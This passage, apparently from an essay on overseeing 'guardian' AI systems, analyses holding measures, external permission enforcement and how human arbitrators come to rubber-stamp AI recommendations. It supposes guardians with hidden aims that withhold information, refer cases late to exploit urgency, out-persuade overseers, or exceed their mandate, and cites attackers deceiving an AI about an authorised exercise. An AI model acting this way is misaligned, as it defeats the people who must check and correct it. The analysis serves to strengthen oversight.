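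*L* should also include only the harm that comes from waiting for the arbitrators. If acting today would limit an outbreak's harm to 1,000 units and the outbreak doubles every three days, the delay formula gives about 260 more units of harm for a one-day wait. The threshold for a 24-hour hold is about 8% in this case. Waiting adds less harm when a threat grows slowly, so guardians have less reason to act alone against slow threats.

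**Irreversible actions.** The rule assumes that a hold does no further harm once it ends. If a needless disconnection would also do 500 units of permanent harm, because a patient missed a treatment, the threshold rises from 2.3% to 34%. Even 34% is too low, because it ignores the value of learning more before acting. A guardian can often wait an hour and still choose either option, but an irreversible action removes that choice. A guardian for crops could quarantine a field for a week, but it should wait for a ruling before burning the field.

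A guardian that overestimates the loss from a threat will hold too readily. If the true loss is 100 units, the correct threshold is a 19% chance of a real threat, but a guardian that estimates 1,000 will hold at 2.3%, and one that estimates a million will hold at 1 in 42,000. A large enough estimate justifies holding on almost any suspicion, which is a serious problem for systems designed solely to prevent catastrophes. The founders could cap the loss a guardian may claim, or set a minimum probability. They would also need someone else to estimate *c*, because the network guardian doesn't monitor the wards that a hold would harm most.

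### The trading pause of 6 May 2010

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. At the bottom of the fall, the Chicago exchange CME automatically paused trading in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

CME had designed the pause to interrupt cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price falls to a certain level. Each sale can trigger the next by pushing the price down further. If the waiting orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six points, CME's software stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Meanwhile, traders can change or cancel their orders and enter most kinds of new ones. CME had chosen both numbers beforehand, so nobody had to decide anything on the day. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events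 of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), notes that the pause had already taken effect several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

CME's executive chairman told Congress that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second, and that the pause began at 2:45:28 pm New York time (Duffy, 2010, *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*). Trading resumed five seconds later, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. Many individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes, and some briefly traded at one cent.

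The evidence does not establish that the five-second pause stopped the crash. CME had an interest in crediting its own software, and Duffy also testified that buyers had returned and the price had begun to rise from its low just before the pause. Individual shares aren't a reliable comparison either, because many had fewer buyers to begin with. The pause probably helped, though. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure eased and buying increased after it, even though the fund whose large order had contributed to the crash kept selling until 2:51. The regulators' final report, reprinted in part in the blog post *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010), concluded that a pause can give traders time to reassess and allow orderly trading to resume.

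The same report warned that many firms also have private rules for when to stop trading, and that if they all withdraw at once there may be nobody left to buy. The exchanges weren't coordinated either, and the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other venues did not. Duffy argued that this sent orders to venues with fewer buyers and made the falls worse, while others thought the slowdown had steadied prices by attracting new buyers. The regulators' preliminary report did not settle the disagreement.

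Under a rule the SEC approved in June 2010, every US exchange had to halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug 15 Flash Crash* (2016) notes that incompatible procedures for resuming trading seemed to worsen a later fall in share prices, on 24 August 2015. Hospitals that reconnect in different ways and at different times could similarly let an intruder back in.

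The analogy is limited because a market pause can work without a ruling. Buyers may return on their own after a moment to think, and five seconds without trading does very little harm. An intruder, however, will still be in the network when a five-second disconnection ends. Even for markets, an advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

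### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were on course to collide at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision avoidance system. When two equipped aircraft get too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Swiss air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both flights. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, and FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, by the US aviation regulator, reconstruct the last minute:

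- **21:34:49:** The controller told the Tupolev to descend.
- **21:34:56:** TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing descended. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.
- **21:35:03:** The controller repeated his order. Ten seconds later he told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, although it was approaching from the left.
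- **21:35:19:** The Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on TCAS's instructions. The controller didn't take in the message, because he was dealing with a third aircraft at another screen.
- **21:35:32:** The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people.

The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone lines. A German controller saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich.

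Each crew was following its own rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's orders. The BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. They allowed both orders of priority. Either one would probably have prevented this collision if both crews and the controller had known and followed it.

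The Überlingen collision followed a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after a controller confused their flight numbers and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew obeyed him despite a TCAS instruction to climb, and the sudden manoeuvre that avoided a collision seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators' recommendations did not reach the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, until a few weeks after Überlingen.

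ICAO then strengthened its procedures to stress that pilots should follow TCAS and never manoeuvre against it, and set a new standard for what airlines' manuals must say about collision avoidance. The changes applied from 27 November 2003. In 2008 engineers published a new version of TCAS that could reverse its instructions in more situations, including some in which both aircraft are moving the same way. BFU had also recommended sending TCAS instructions to controllers automatically, so that controllers would no longer depend on a radio call from a busy crew.

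### When two holding measures collide

Guardians could cause similar problems even if they all follow the rules. Suppose the network guardian is allowed to cut a hospital's main connection for an hour, and the disease guardian is allowed to switch laboratory reports to a backup connection whenever they stop arriving. Both measures are small and reversible. But if the network guardian cuts the main connection to contain an intruder, the reports stop and the disease guardian opens the backup, which gives the intruder a way out of the hospital's network.

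Suppose the arbitrator on duty has seen only the disease guardian's alert and tells the hospitals to reconnect. Six do, but the other five follow the network guardian and stay disconnected. The intruder can then move among the six, and the disease guardian still has no reports from the other five.

One precaution is to make the measures complementary, as TCAS does. When the network guardian disconnects a hospital, the disease guardian could ask staff to telephone their results instead of opening the backup. Engineers could also look for conflicts in advance. Three guardians with 20 permitted measures each have 1,200 pairs of measures from different guardians, which software could probably simulate. There are also 8,000 combinations of three, and the harm each causes may depend on circumstances the simulation leaves out.

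The founders could set an order of priority for the first hour of any conflict that the engineers miss. A fixed order is too crude to settle a whole case, but for an hour its crudeness may matter less than having everyone follow the same instruction.

Aviation's choice to put the automatic system first is harder to copy. TCAS deals with one narrow problem, mostly by telling pilots to climb or descend, and both crews want to avoid a collision. A guardian's measure may last for hours and harm people the guardian doesn't monitor, so the arbitrators need the power to end it early. Their order should reach both guardians and all eleven hospitals through one channel, and the hospitals should follow the network guardian until the order arrives. Whoever gives the order would also need to see every measure in force, information the Zurich controller didn't have.

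### Enforcing permission outside the guardian

All these limits depend on the guardian keeping to them. In a 2026 article on military AI for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that a mechanism separate from the AI should enforce its permissions. A system's own safeguards share its blind spots, so someone who can mislead the system may also be able to persuade it to ignore its limits. One of Oktenli's examples is a cyberattack disclosed in 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise.

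Oktenli would put the binding check at the point where the action takes effect, partly in hardware that the AI doesn't control. How much the AI may do alone depends on the stakes and on whether people can reverse the action. Before a high-stakes action, the system must wait a limited time for authorisation, and it aborts if none arrives.

In the hospital case, the equipment that connects each hospital could accept only disconnection orders within the permitted scope, and reconnect the hospital automatically after an hour unless it receives an extension signed by the arbitrators. The disconnection would then expire even if the guardian did not cooperate.

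Aborting by default suits a missile strike better than a spreading intruder, because doing nothing about the intruder can harm the hospitals more than acting. A holding measure therefore needs two defaults. The guardian may begin a small, reversible action without approval, but it needs approval to continue it.

External enforcement also has gaps. Oktenli himself warns that checking each action separately can miss harm caused by the sequence, so the equipment would have to count actions across all eleven hospitals. It could confirm that an order covers only one hospital, but not that the intruder exists. Attackers might also target the equipment. The article argues for a requirement and reports no tests of a working system.

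### Why temporary measures last

Once a measure is in force, ending it can look more dangerous than continuing it. If the arbitrators reconnect the hospitals and the intruder returns, everyone will know who made the decision, whereas the harm from extending the disconnection needlessly is spread over many patients and is harder to trace to the arbitrators. They may also accept the guardian's account too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice without checking it enough.

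The work needed to reverse a temporary measure isn't always a reason to extend it. If reconnecting the hospitals takes 20 units of work, an extension usually just postpones that work, because they will need to reconnect eventually. The arbitrators should compare the harm that another day would prevent with the harm it would do. If technicians have searched the servers and the chance of a remaining intruder has fallen from 10% to 1%, the arbitrators can no longer use the earlier figures to justify another 24 hours.

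A day without incident is hard to interpret, because either the measure worked or there was no threat. The arbitrators could reconnect one hospital first and watch it closely, which would give them some evidence at limited risk.

Governments have a long record of extending emergency powers. The Roman Republic could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but only for up to six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. Rost recounts the classic success of 458 BC, when Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned. Four centuries later, Julius Caesar became dictator for life. According to Rost, the limits worked only while the dictator's advantage over others was modest, his community expected him to step down, and he would face consequences if he didn't.

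The philosopher Giorgio Agamben argues that emergency rule became a normal way of governing during the twentieth century. John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino trace the problem to design, because the mechanisms for granting emergency powers are stronger than those for ending them. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times before it ended almost two years later. Each extension had an expiry date, so expiry dates alone don't keep a measure short.

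Some of those renewals may have been justified, since some emergencies do last, but that history suggests making each extension harder to get than the one before. The founders could require more votes each time and the legislature's approval for anything beyond a month. A hard limit would be more reliable, but it could force the hospitals to reconnect while the intruder was still there.

The Roman safeguards may be even weaker for guardian AIs. A dictator had a reputation to protect and a community to return to, but neither is guaranteed to matter to an AI system. The arbitrators are in a better position if they can end a measure themselves, though they still need to understand whether it is helping.

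### Threats missing from the list

A list of permitted measures, like a specification written in advance, covers only what its writers foresaw. The US stock market had market-wide circuit breakers during the flash crash of May 2010, but they were not triggered. The Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, at a time of day when only a 20% fall would have stopped trading.

The wheat fungus is a harder case, since no guardian has permission to act on it. One remedy is to define some measures by their effects instead of by the threat they address. For example, a guardian might be allowed to delay any shipment for 24 hours if the goods won't spoil and nobody urgently needs them. This would cover unforeseen dangers, but it would also let a disease guardian interfere with trade in goods it knows little about. The limits on how widely and how often a guardian could use such a measure would have to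 be much tighter than for a familiar threat.

The other remedy is to let a person on duty authorise an unlisted measure for a few hours. That should be fast enough for a crop disease, and probably for many intrusions. Neither the list nor the person would stop a new kind of threat that does its damage in seconds.

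## How arbitrators become rubber stamps

Every arrangement described so far, from pooling evidence to reviewing holding measures, ends with a human ruling. That ruling protects nobody if the arbitrators would have approved the guardian's plan whatever it contained. This rubber-stamping can happen even when arbitrators are neither lazy nor corrupt. They may defer because the guardian is usually right, they have stopped checking, they have no time to check, or its arguments are so persuasive.

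### When deferring makes sense

Suppose a case turns on a question of fact, such as whether an intruder has reached a hospital's laboratory server. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Whichever answer is true, the guardian gets it right 95% of the time and the arbitrator 75%, and their errors are independent. Over 400 such cases, the average result would be:

| | Arbitrator right | Arbitrator wrong |
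|---|---|---|
| Guardian right | 285 | 95 |
| Guardian wrong | 15 | 5 |

They disagree in 110 cases, and the guardian is right in 95 of those, or about 86%. Dividing the guardian's odds of being right by the arbitrator's gives the same answer:

(0.95 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 19 ÷ 3, or about 6.3 to 1

An arbitrator would be right in 300 of the 400 cases if she always followed her own judgement, and in 380 if she always deferred to the guardian. If she knows nothing about a case except these success rates, she should never overrule the guardian.

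The answer changes if real threats are rare. Suppose only one suspected intrusion in ten is real, the guardian reports an intruder, and the arbitrator thinks it is a false alarm. The odds of an intruder are 1/9 × 19 ÷ 3, or about 0.7 to 1, a probability of 41%. She should trust her own view, even though the guardian is far more accurate than she is. Guardians would spend much of their time looking for rare events, so arbitrators would need to know how often each kind of alarm turns out to be real.

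An arbitrator may also know something that the guardian doesn't. Her average of 75% includes cases where she is guessing and cases where she has just spoken to the technician who examined the server. If that conversation makes her 98% reliable on this question, she is right in about 72% of her disagreements with the guardian. Overruling the guardian makes sense when she has that kind of evidence, but seldom when she only has a different impression.

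The 95% figure may not hold for disputes between guardians, since a guardian's record comes mostly from routine work. A guardian with hidden aims could also be accurate on everything except the few cases that matter to those aims. Neither the calculation nor the voting formula applies to questions of value.

### Formal and real authority

The deferring arbitrator has lost what economists call real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes real authority, effective control over a decision, from formal authority, the right to make it. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over what it does.

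In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If she fails and the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could produce something much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability:

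(1 − E) × e

If the arbitrators work out a case for themselves 20% of the time and the guardian does so 95% of the time, the guardian effectively decides 76% of cases. The arbitrators still have formal authority over every case.

In this model, a superior's blind approval is rational only because their interests overlap enough with the subordinate's that the subordinate's proposals are good for the superior on average. The model does not justify deferring to a guardian whose aims the arbitrators have reason to doubt.

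In the model, a subordinate may know something that would help his superior investigate. He shares it only if he expects to do better from her informed choice than from getting his own way. A guardian that nearly always knows which plan it prefers would therefore have little reason to help the arbitrators investigate, unless its aims were very close to theirs. Whether an AI system would behave this way depends on how its developers trained it, but the arbitrators shouldn't assume that a guardian's file contains everything useful.

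Reviewing a decision afterwards weakens formal authority further. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who can stop a project only once it has begun, when stopping it causes some loss. She intervenes only if letting it continue would cause a greater loss, so some projects she dislikes go ahead. Arbitrators who ratify a holding measure are in a similar position. If reconnecting the hospitals would take a day's work, even careful members might approve a disconnection they would have refused beforehand.

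### What an approval rate can't tell you

Arbitrators may rarely overrule a guardian because its recommendations are good, so a low override rate is not enough to show rubber-stamping. The rate could also be low because the arbitrators have influence. Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate who knows his preferred project will fail may not propose it. Similarly, a guardian that had learned what the arbitrators reject might stop proposing it.

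Two panels with the same approval rate can perform differently. Suppose a guardian is right 95% of the time. One panel catches 60% of its mistakes and wrongly rejects 1% of its good recommendations. A second panel doesn't read the files and rejects 4% of recommendations at random. Both approve about 96% of recommendations, but the first reaches the right decision in 97% of cases and the second in 91%, which is worse than the 95% the guardian would achieve with no panel.

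The useful figure is how often arbitrators approve wrong recommendations. Outsiders can rarely measure this in real cases, because they would need to know which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can measure it by planting errors themselves.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, unlike rational deference, can lead people to accept advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, traces the concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with the job of monitoring, which they do badly.

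In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the founding experiments on overreliance on automation. Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it missed about 3% of the same problems, even though the gauges showed both groups the same information. Psychologists call missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it an error of omission, and acting on a wrong recommendation an error of commission.

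Errors of commission were common in a later study of mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the AI and chosen its error rate, so the figures don't predict what happens in a clinic.

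#### Recent trials

Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

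Doctors with error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for the quality of their reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. Use of the AI was optional, but about 70% did use it, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors had been taught to look for errors and still missed many of them. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

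In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision aid diagnosed correctly 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40% when it was not. They tended to feel more confident with the aid, but their confidence didn't depend on whether its suggestion was correct.

Distrust does not always protect people either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. An arbitrator could likewise doubt a plan and still approve it.

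Arbitrators may drift towards approving a guardian's plans partly because approval takes less effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. Approving a guardian's plan takes a signature, whereas rejecting it probably means writing reasons and finding an alternative.

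#### Evidence against a general bias

Some professionals resist machine advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 223 dermatologists images of skin lesions to classify. The dermatologists mostly trusted their own judgment, and they relied more on the AI's advice when it was correct. They were specialists doing a familiar task, which may be why they differed from the nurses.

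Judges are a closer comparison for arbitrators, and the evidence on them is fairly reassuring. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, covers software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the software's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it. Another study found that such recommendations influenced judges less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were getting used to deferring. The review concludes that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance.

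The judges' overrides were not necessarily good ones. The review also discusses a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm by making better use of details in the case file, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a particularly good predictor of misconduct. An arbitrator who often overrules guardians may likewise be relying on a poor predictor.

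Soldiers may be less prone to automation bias than the public too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy to identify a target in a hypothetical scenario, then let them change their answer after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 people from nine countries who had done the same exercise. Their military education and training with AI might explain the difference, but the researchers say they can't prove it. No lives depended on the answers, and more than half of the invited cadets didn't complete the survey.

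People can also err by trusting a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, ten of which described over-reliance or related biases. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or avoided the AI, and in some, trust collapsed after a visible error even though the system was performing as well as could reasonably be expected.

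On this evidence, people don't always defer to machines, but they seem more likely to when the advice is plausible, it is hard to check, and they have little independent information. Those conditions would be common in disputes between guardians. Reliability may also increase deference, since Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Arbitrators who had watched a guardian be right for five years would have good reason to trust it and little practice at noticing its mistakes.

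### Too many cases and too little time

Suppose a guardian submits 200 measures for approval during an eight-hour shift. The arbitrator on duty has 144 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She may notice that an order names the wrong hospital, but she can't reconstruct the evidence of an intruder.

A reviewer who can't assess an AI's reasoning adds delay without adding much safety. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that argued for faster defences goes further, saying there is little point in having a human reviewer unless she repeats the AI's work, in which case there is little point in using the AI. But checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and the piece itself accepts that reviewers catch obvious mistakes and provide feedback that improves the system.

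The share of errors a review must catch to be worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay does. Suppose 5% of a guardian's recommendations are wrong, each wrong one would do 100 units of harm, and waiting for approval does 2 units of harm every time. A perfect review would prevent an average of 5 units of harm per case, so review is worthwhile only if it catches more than 40% of the errors. The threshold is higher if reviewers also reject some good recommendations. A hurried review that catches 10% of the errors prevents only half a unit of harm per case, which is less than the delay causes.

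#### Lavender and the digital escorts

The best-known alleged example is Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to generate targets in Gaza. According to reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, summarised in the Cipher Brief piece, operators were under extreme pressure to strike quickly and formally approved strikes based on lists they couldn't meaningfully verify.

Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept. If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when commanders settled how sure the system had to be, and slowing down the operators might have changed little. Similarly, whoever sets the thresholds for a guardian's holding measures could have more influence than the arbitrator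 who reviews each measure.

A lack of skill can have the same effect as a lack of time. In one case that didn't involve AI, the Pentagon restricted foreign nationals' access to its sensitive systems, but Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud services. To comply, Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes for them. According to a 2025 ProPublica investigation recounted in The Cipher Brief piece, the escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were implementing. An escort who didn't know what a command did couldn't have told whether it was malicious, even with all day to study it.

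#### How often people approve AI agents' requests

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Some users probably approved requests without reading them, but many requests are for harmless actions such as running a test, so the figure alone doesn't show how much users checked.

A study the company published in February suggests that users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. But the company was reporting on its own customers, most of whom can undo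 a mistake in their code fairly easily, whereas the harm to patients in a disconnected hospital may be irreversible.

#### Why urgency favours approval

Time pressure can make it rational to approve a plan without checking it. In Aghion and Tirole's model of urgent decisions, a superior must choose between investigating a proposal and starting it at once. Suppose a guardian's plan does, on average, 80% as much good per hour as the best plan. The arbitrators need an average of one hour to find the best plan, with the same chance of success in every minute, and no plan starts until they decide.

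An hour's delay then loses 0.8 units of benefit. Finding the better plan gains 0.2 units for every hour left. Investigating is worthwhile only while more than four hours remain, because 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. With ten hours left, the arbitrators should investigate for up to six and then approve the guardian's plan if they have found nothing better. With three hours left, they should approve it straight away.

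A guardian whose plan the arbitrators would dislike could exploit this by referring the case late. Aghion and Tirole note that a late proposal might therefore be a warning sign and deserve closer attention. But an honest guardian that has only just detected a fast intruder would also refer its case late.

### Persuasion

So far the arbitrators have deferred with little encouragement, but a guardian can also argue for its plan. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

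In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

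Most of the debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length. Without those limits, it replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

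The extra words mattered because they contained more claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when restricted. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it made inaccurate claims.

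The AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. Participants talked to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had collected for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the professionals raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on people's opinions had faded when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. The fading would be little help to arbitrators, who have to rule within hours of hearing the argument.

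The participants weren't experts deciding a real case, and each heard from only one side, whereas arbitrators would have technicians to consult and would hear from an opposing guardian. If both guardians were equally persuasive, their effects might largely cancel out, though the study didn't test this. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's lead was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones.

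Unequal contests are a bigger worry. In the hospital case, a person speaks for the patients in the wards. She would be in the same position as the debaters, facing two guardians that can each produce pages of claims while she types a paragraph. The arbitrators might conclude that the patients simply had the weaker case.

### Why a panel may not help

Adding members to a panel doesn't make it more reliable if they all follow the same AI briefing. In the earlier voting example, a majority of the five independent members was right 94% of the time. If all five follow one briefing that is only as reliable as a single member, the panel is right 80% of the time.

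It doesn't take all five to lose the benefit:

| Members who follow the briefing | Panel is right |
|---|---|
| None or one | 94% |
| Two | 90% |
| Three or more | 80% |

Once three of the five members follow the briefing, they form a majority, and the other two cannot change the result even if they judge independently.

Unanimity also becomes misleading. If the odds of a real threat start even and one member's vote to act raises them to 4 to 1, five independent votes to act would raise them to 1,024 to 1, but five votes based on the same briefing would leave them at 4 to 1. A legislature reading the record would see the same 5–0 vote in both cases.

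A shared briefing can still improve decisions. If each member were right only 75% of the time, a majority of five independent members would be right about 90% of the time, so the panel would do better to follow a briefing that was right 95% of the time. But it would then add nothing to the briefing. If the panel exists to protect against the guardian's own errors, it would fail to do so, even though its decisions would be right more often.

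Members may also study a case less because others are studying it. Aghion and Tirole show that when several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate. For example, suppose that understanding a case is worth 0.6 units and that having a probability *E* of understanding it takes effort equivalent to *E*²/2 units. An arbitrator working alone would study enough to have a 60% chance of understanding the case. Five members who each count a fifth of the benefit would each study enough to have about an 8% chance, and the chance that at least one of them understood the case would fall to 36%.

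This result depends on the members' motives and on how quickly checking gets harder as a member does more of it. If each member cared about the outcome as much as a lone arbitrator would, the chance that somebody understood the case would rise to 71%. In Aghion and Tirole's model, more monitors can also help when a little checking is easy for each of them and a lot is very hard. Larger panels don't necessarily check less, but there may be cases where nobody reads the appendix because each member expects a colleague to have read it.

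### The surveillance court

For decades, critics have accused the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of rubber-stamping government requests. Its judges decide whether the government may conduct certain surveillance, such as wiretapping suspected foreign agents in the United States. They meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. The court has historically approved more than 99% of the applications it formally decided.

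Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told senators in 2013 that this figure was misleading. It counted only final applications and left out those the government had altered or withdrawn after the court raised concerns. The court kept its own count from July to September that year and found that its questions or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted.

A body that approves almost everything but changes a quarter of it clearly has some influence. The government's lawyers knew what the judges would refuse, so most of the court's influence came before the formal decision, much as Aghion and Tirole's point about self-censorship would suggest. However, the count came from the court itself and covered only three months. It doesn't show how important the changes were or whether the judges missed worse problems.

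Judges on the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. Some of the missing facts weakened the government's case, but the judges had no practical way of learning them because nobody represented Page.

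The court therefore influenced what the government asked for, but had much less protection against a misleading file. The same could be true of arbitrators, who might regularly shorten a disconnection from a week to 48 hours and still approve one based on an intruder that doesn't exist. Their job could be harder than the judges', because they may not be able to follow a guardian AI's reasoning the way an experienced lawyer can follow another lawyer's application.

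### When the checks fail together

Rost's 2026 argument about the limits of governance suggests that the usual ways of catching such failures may not be separate safeguards. An institution can publish its reasons, answer questions about them, and face sanctions if it performs badly. One of these checks can make up for weakness in another. If a central bank explains itself poorly, for example, legislators can still question its governor and eventually appoint someone else.

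An arbitration body might have advocates, a vote, written reasons and a legislature that reviews its rulings. If no one involved can evaluate the network guardian's claim about the intruder, the later stages mostly repeat the first mistake. Rost also describes how a crisis can widen an AI's powers. A capable system exceeds its mandate, the intervention works, and its success makes people likely to approve it afterwards. Arbitrators who ratified such an action might be right about that emergency but still lead everyone to treat the mandate as optional.

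The best reply starts from two limits that Rost acknowledges. The argument concerns a single AI far more capable than any human institution, and several systems that check one another might avoid some of the failures. Overseers can also sometimes judge results without understanding the reasoning behind them. A technician can check a server for an intruder without knowing how the network guardian detected one. That check can still work when the guardian's reasoning is too complicated to follow, so it restores some of the independence that Rost thinks would disappear.

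Rost also separates opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when people lack the tools to inspect it, and incomprehensible when they couldn't understand it even if they could see all of it. Narrow guardians may often be only opaque, at least to specialists in the guardians' domains. If so, the arbitrators' difficulty is partly an engineering problem that better tools could reduce.

This reply is convincing for facts that people can check. It is much weaker for forecasts, since people may never learn whether a danger was real once a guardian has acted on it. Another guardian could offer a second forecast, but it might depend on the first guardian's sensors. The arbitrators could then know a lot about the server and still have little basis for judging the prediction that decided the case.

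## Ways to keep the arbitrators' judgment independent

Arbitrators who defer to a guardian because they know less than it does need better information, and those who have stopped checking need a reason to start again. The remedies below address different causes of rubber-stamping, and most take time that an emergency may not allow. Researchers have tested some of the remedies on volunteers and on AI judges, but the results may not apply to a body that rules on guardians.

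### Judging before seeing the advice

The easiest remedy is to show arbitrators the evidence before the guardians' recommendations. In the hospital case, a clerk would give each member the network logs and outbreak figures without either guardian's recommendation. Before reading the guardians' plans, each member would privately write down how likely she thinks the intruder is to reach the laboratories and which option she prefers. If she later changed her mind, she would have to explain why.

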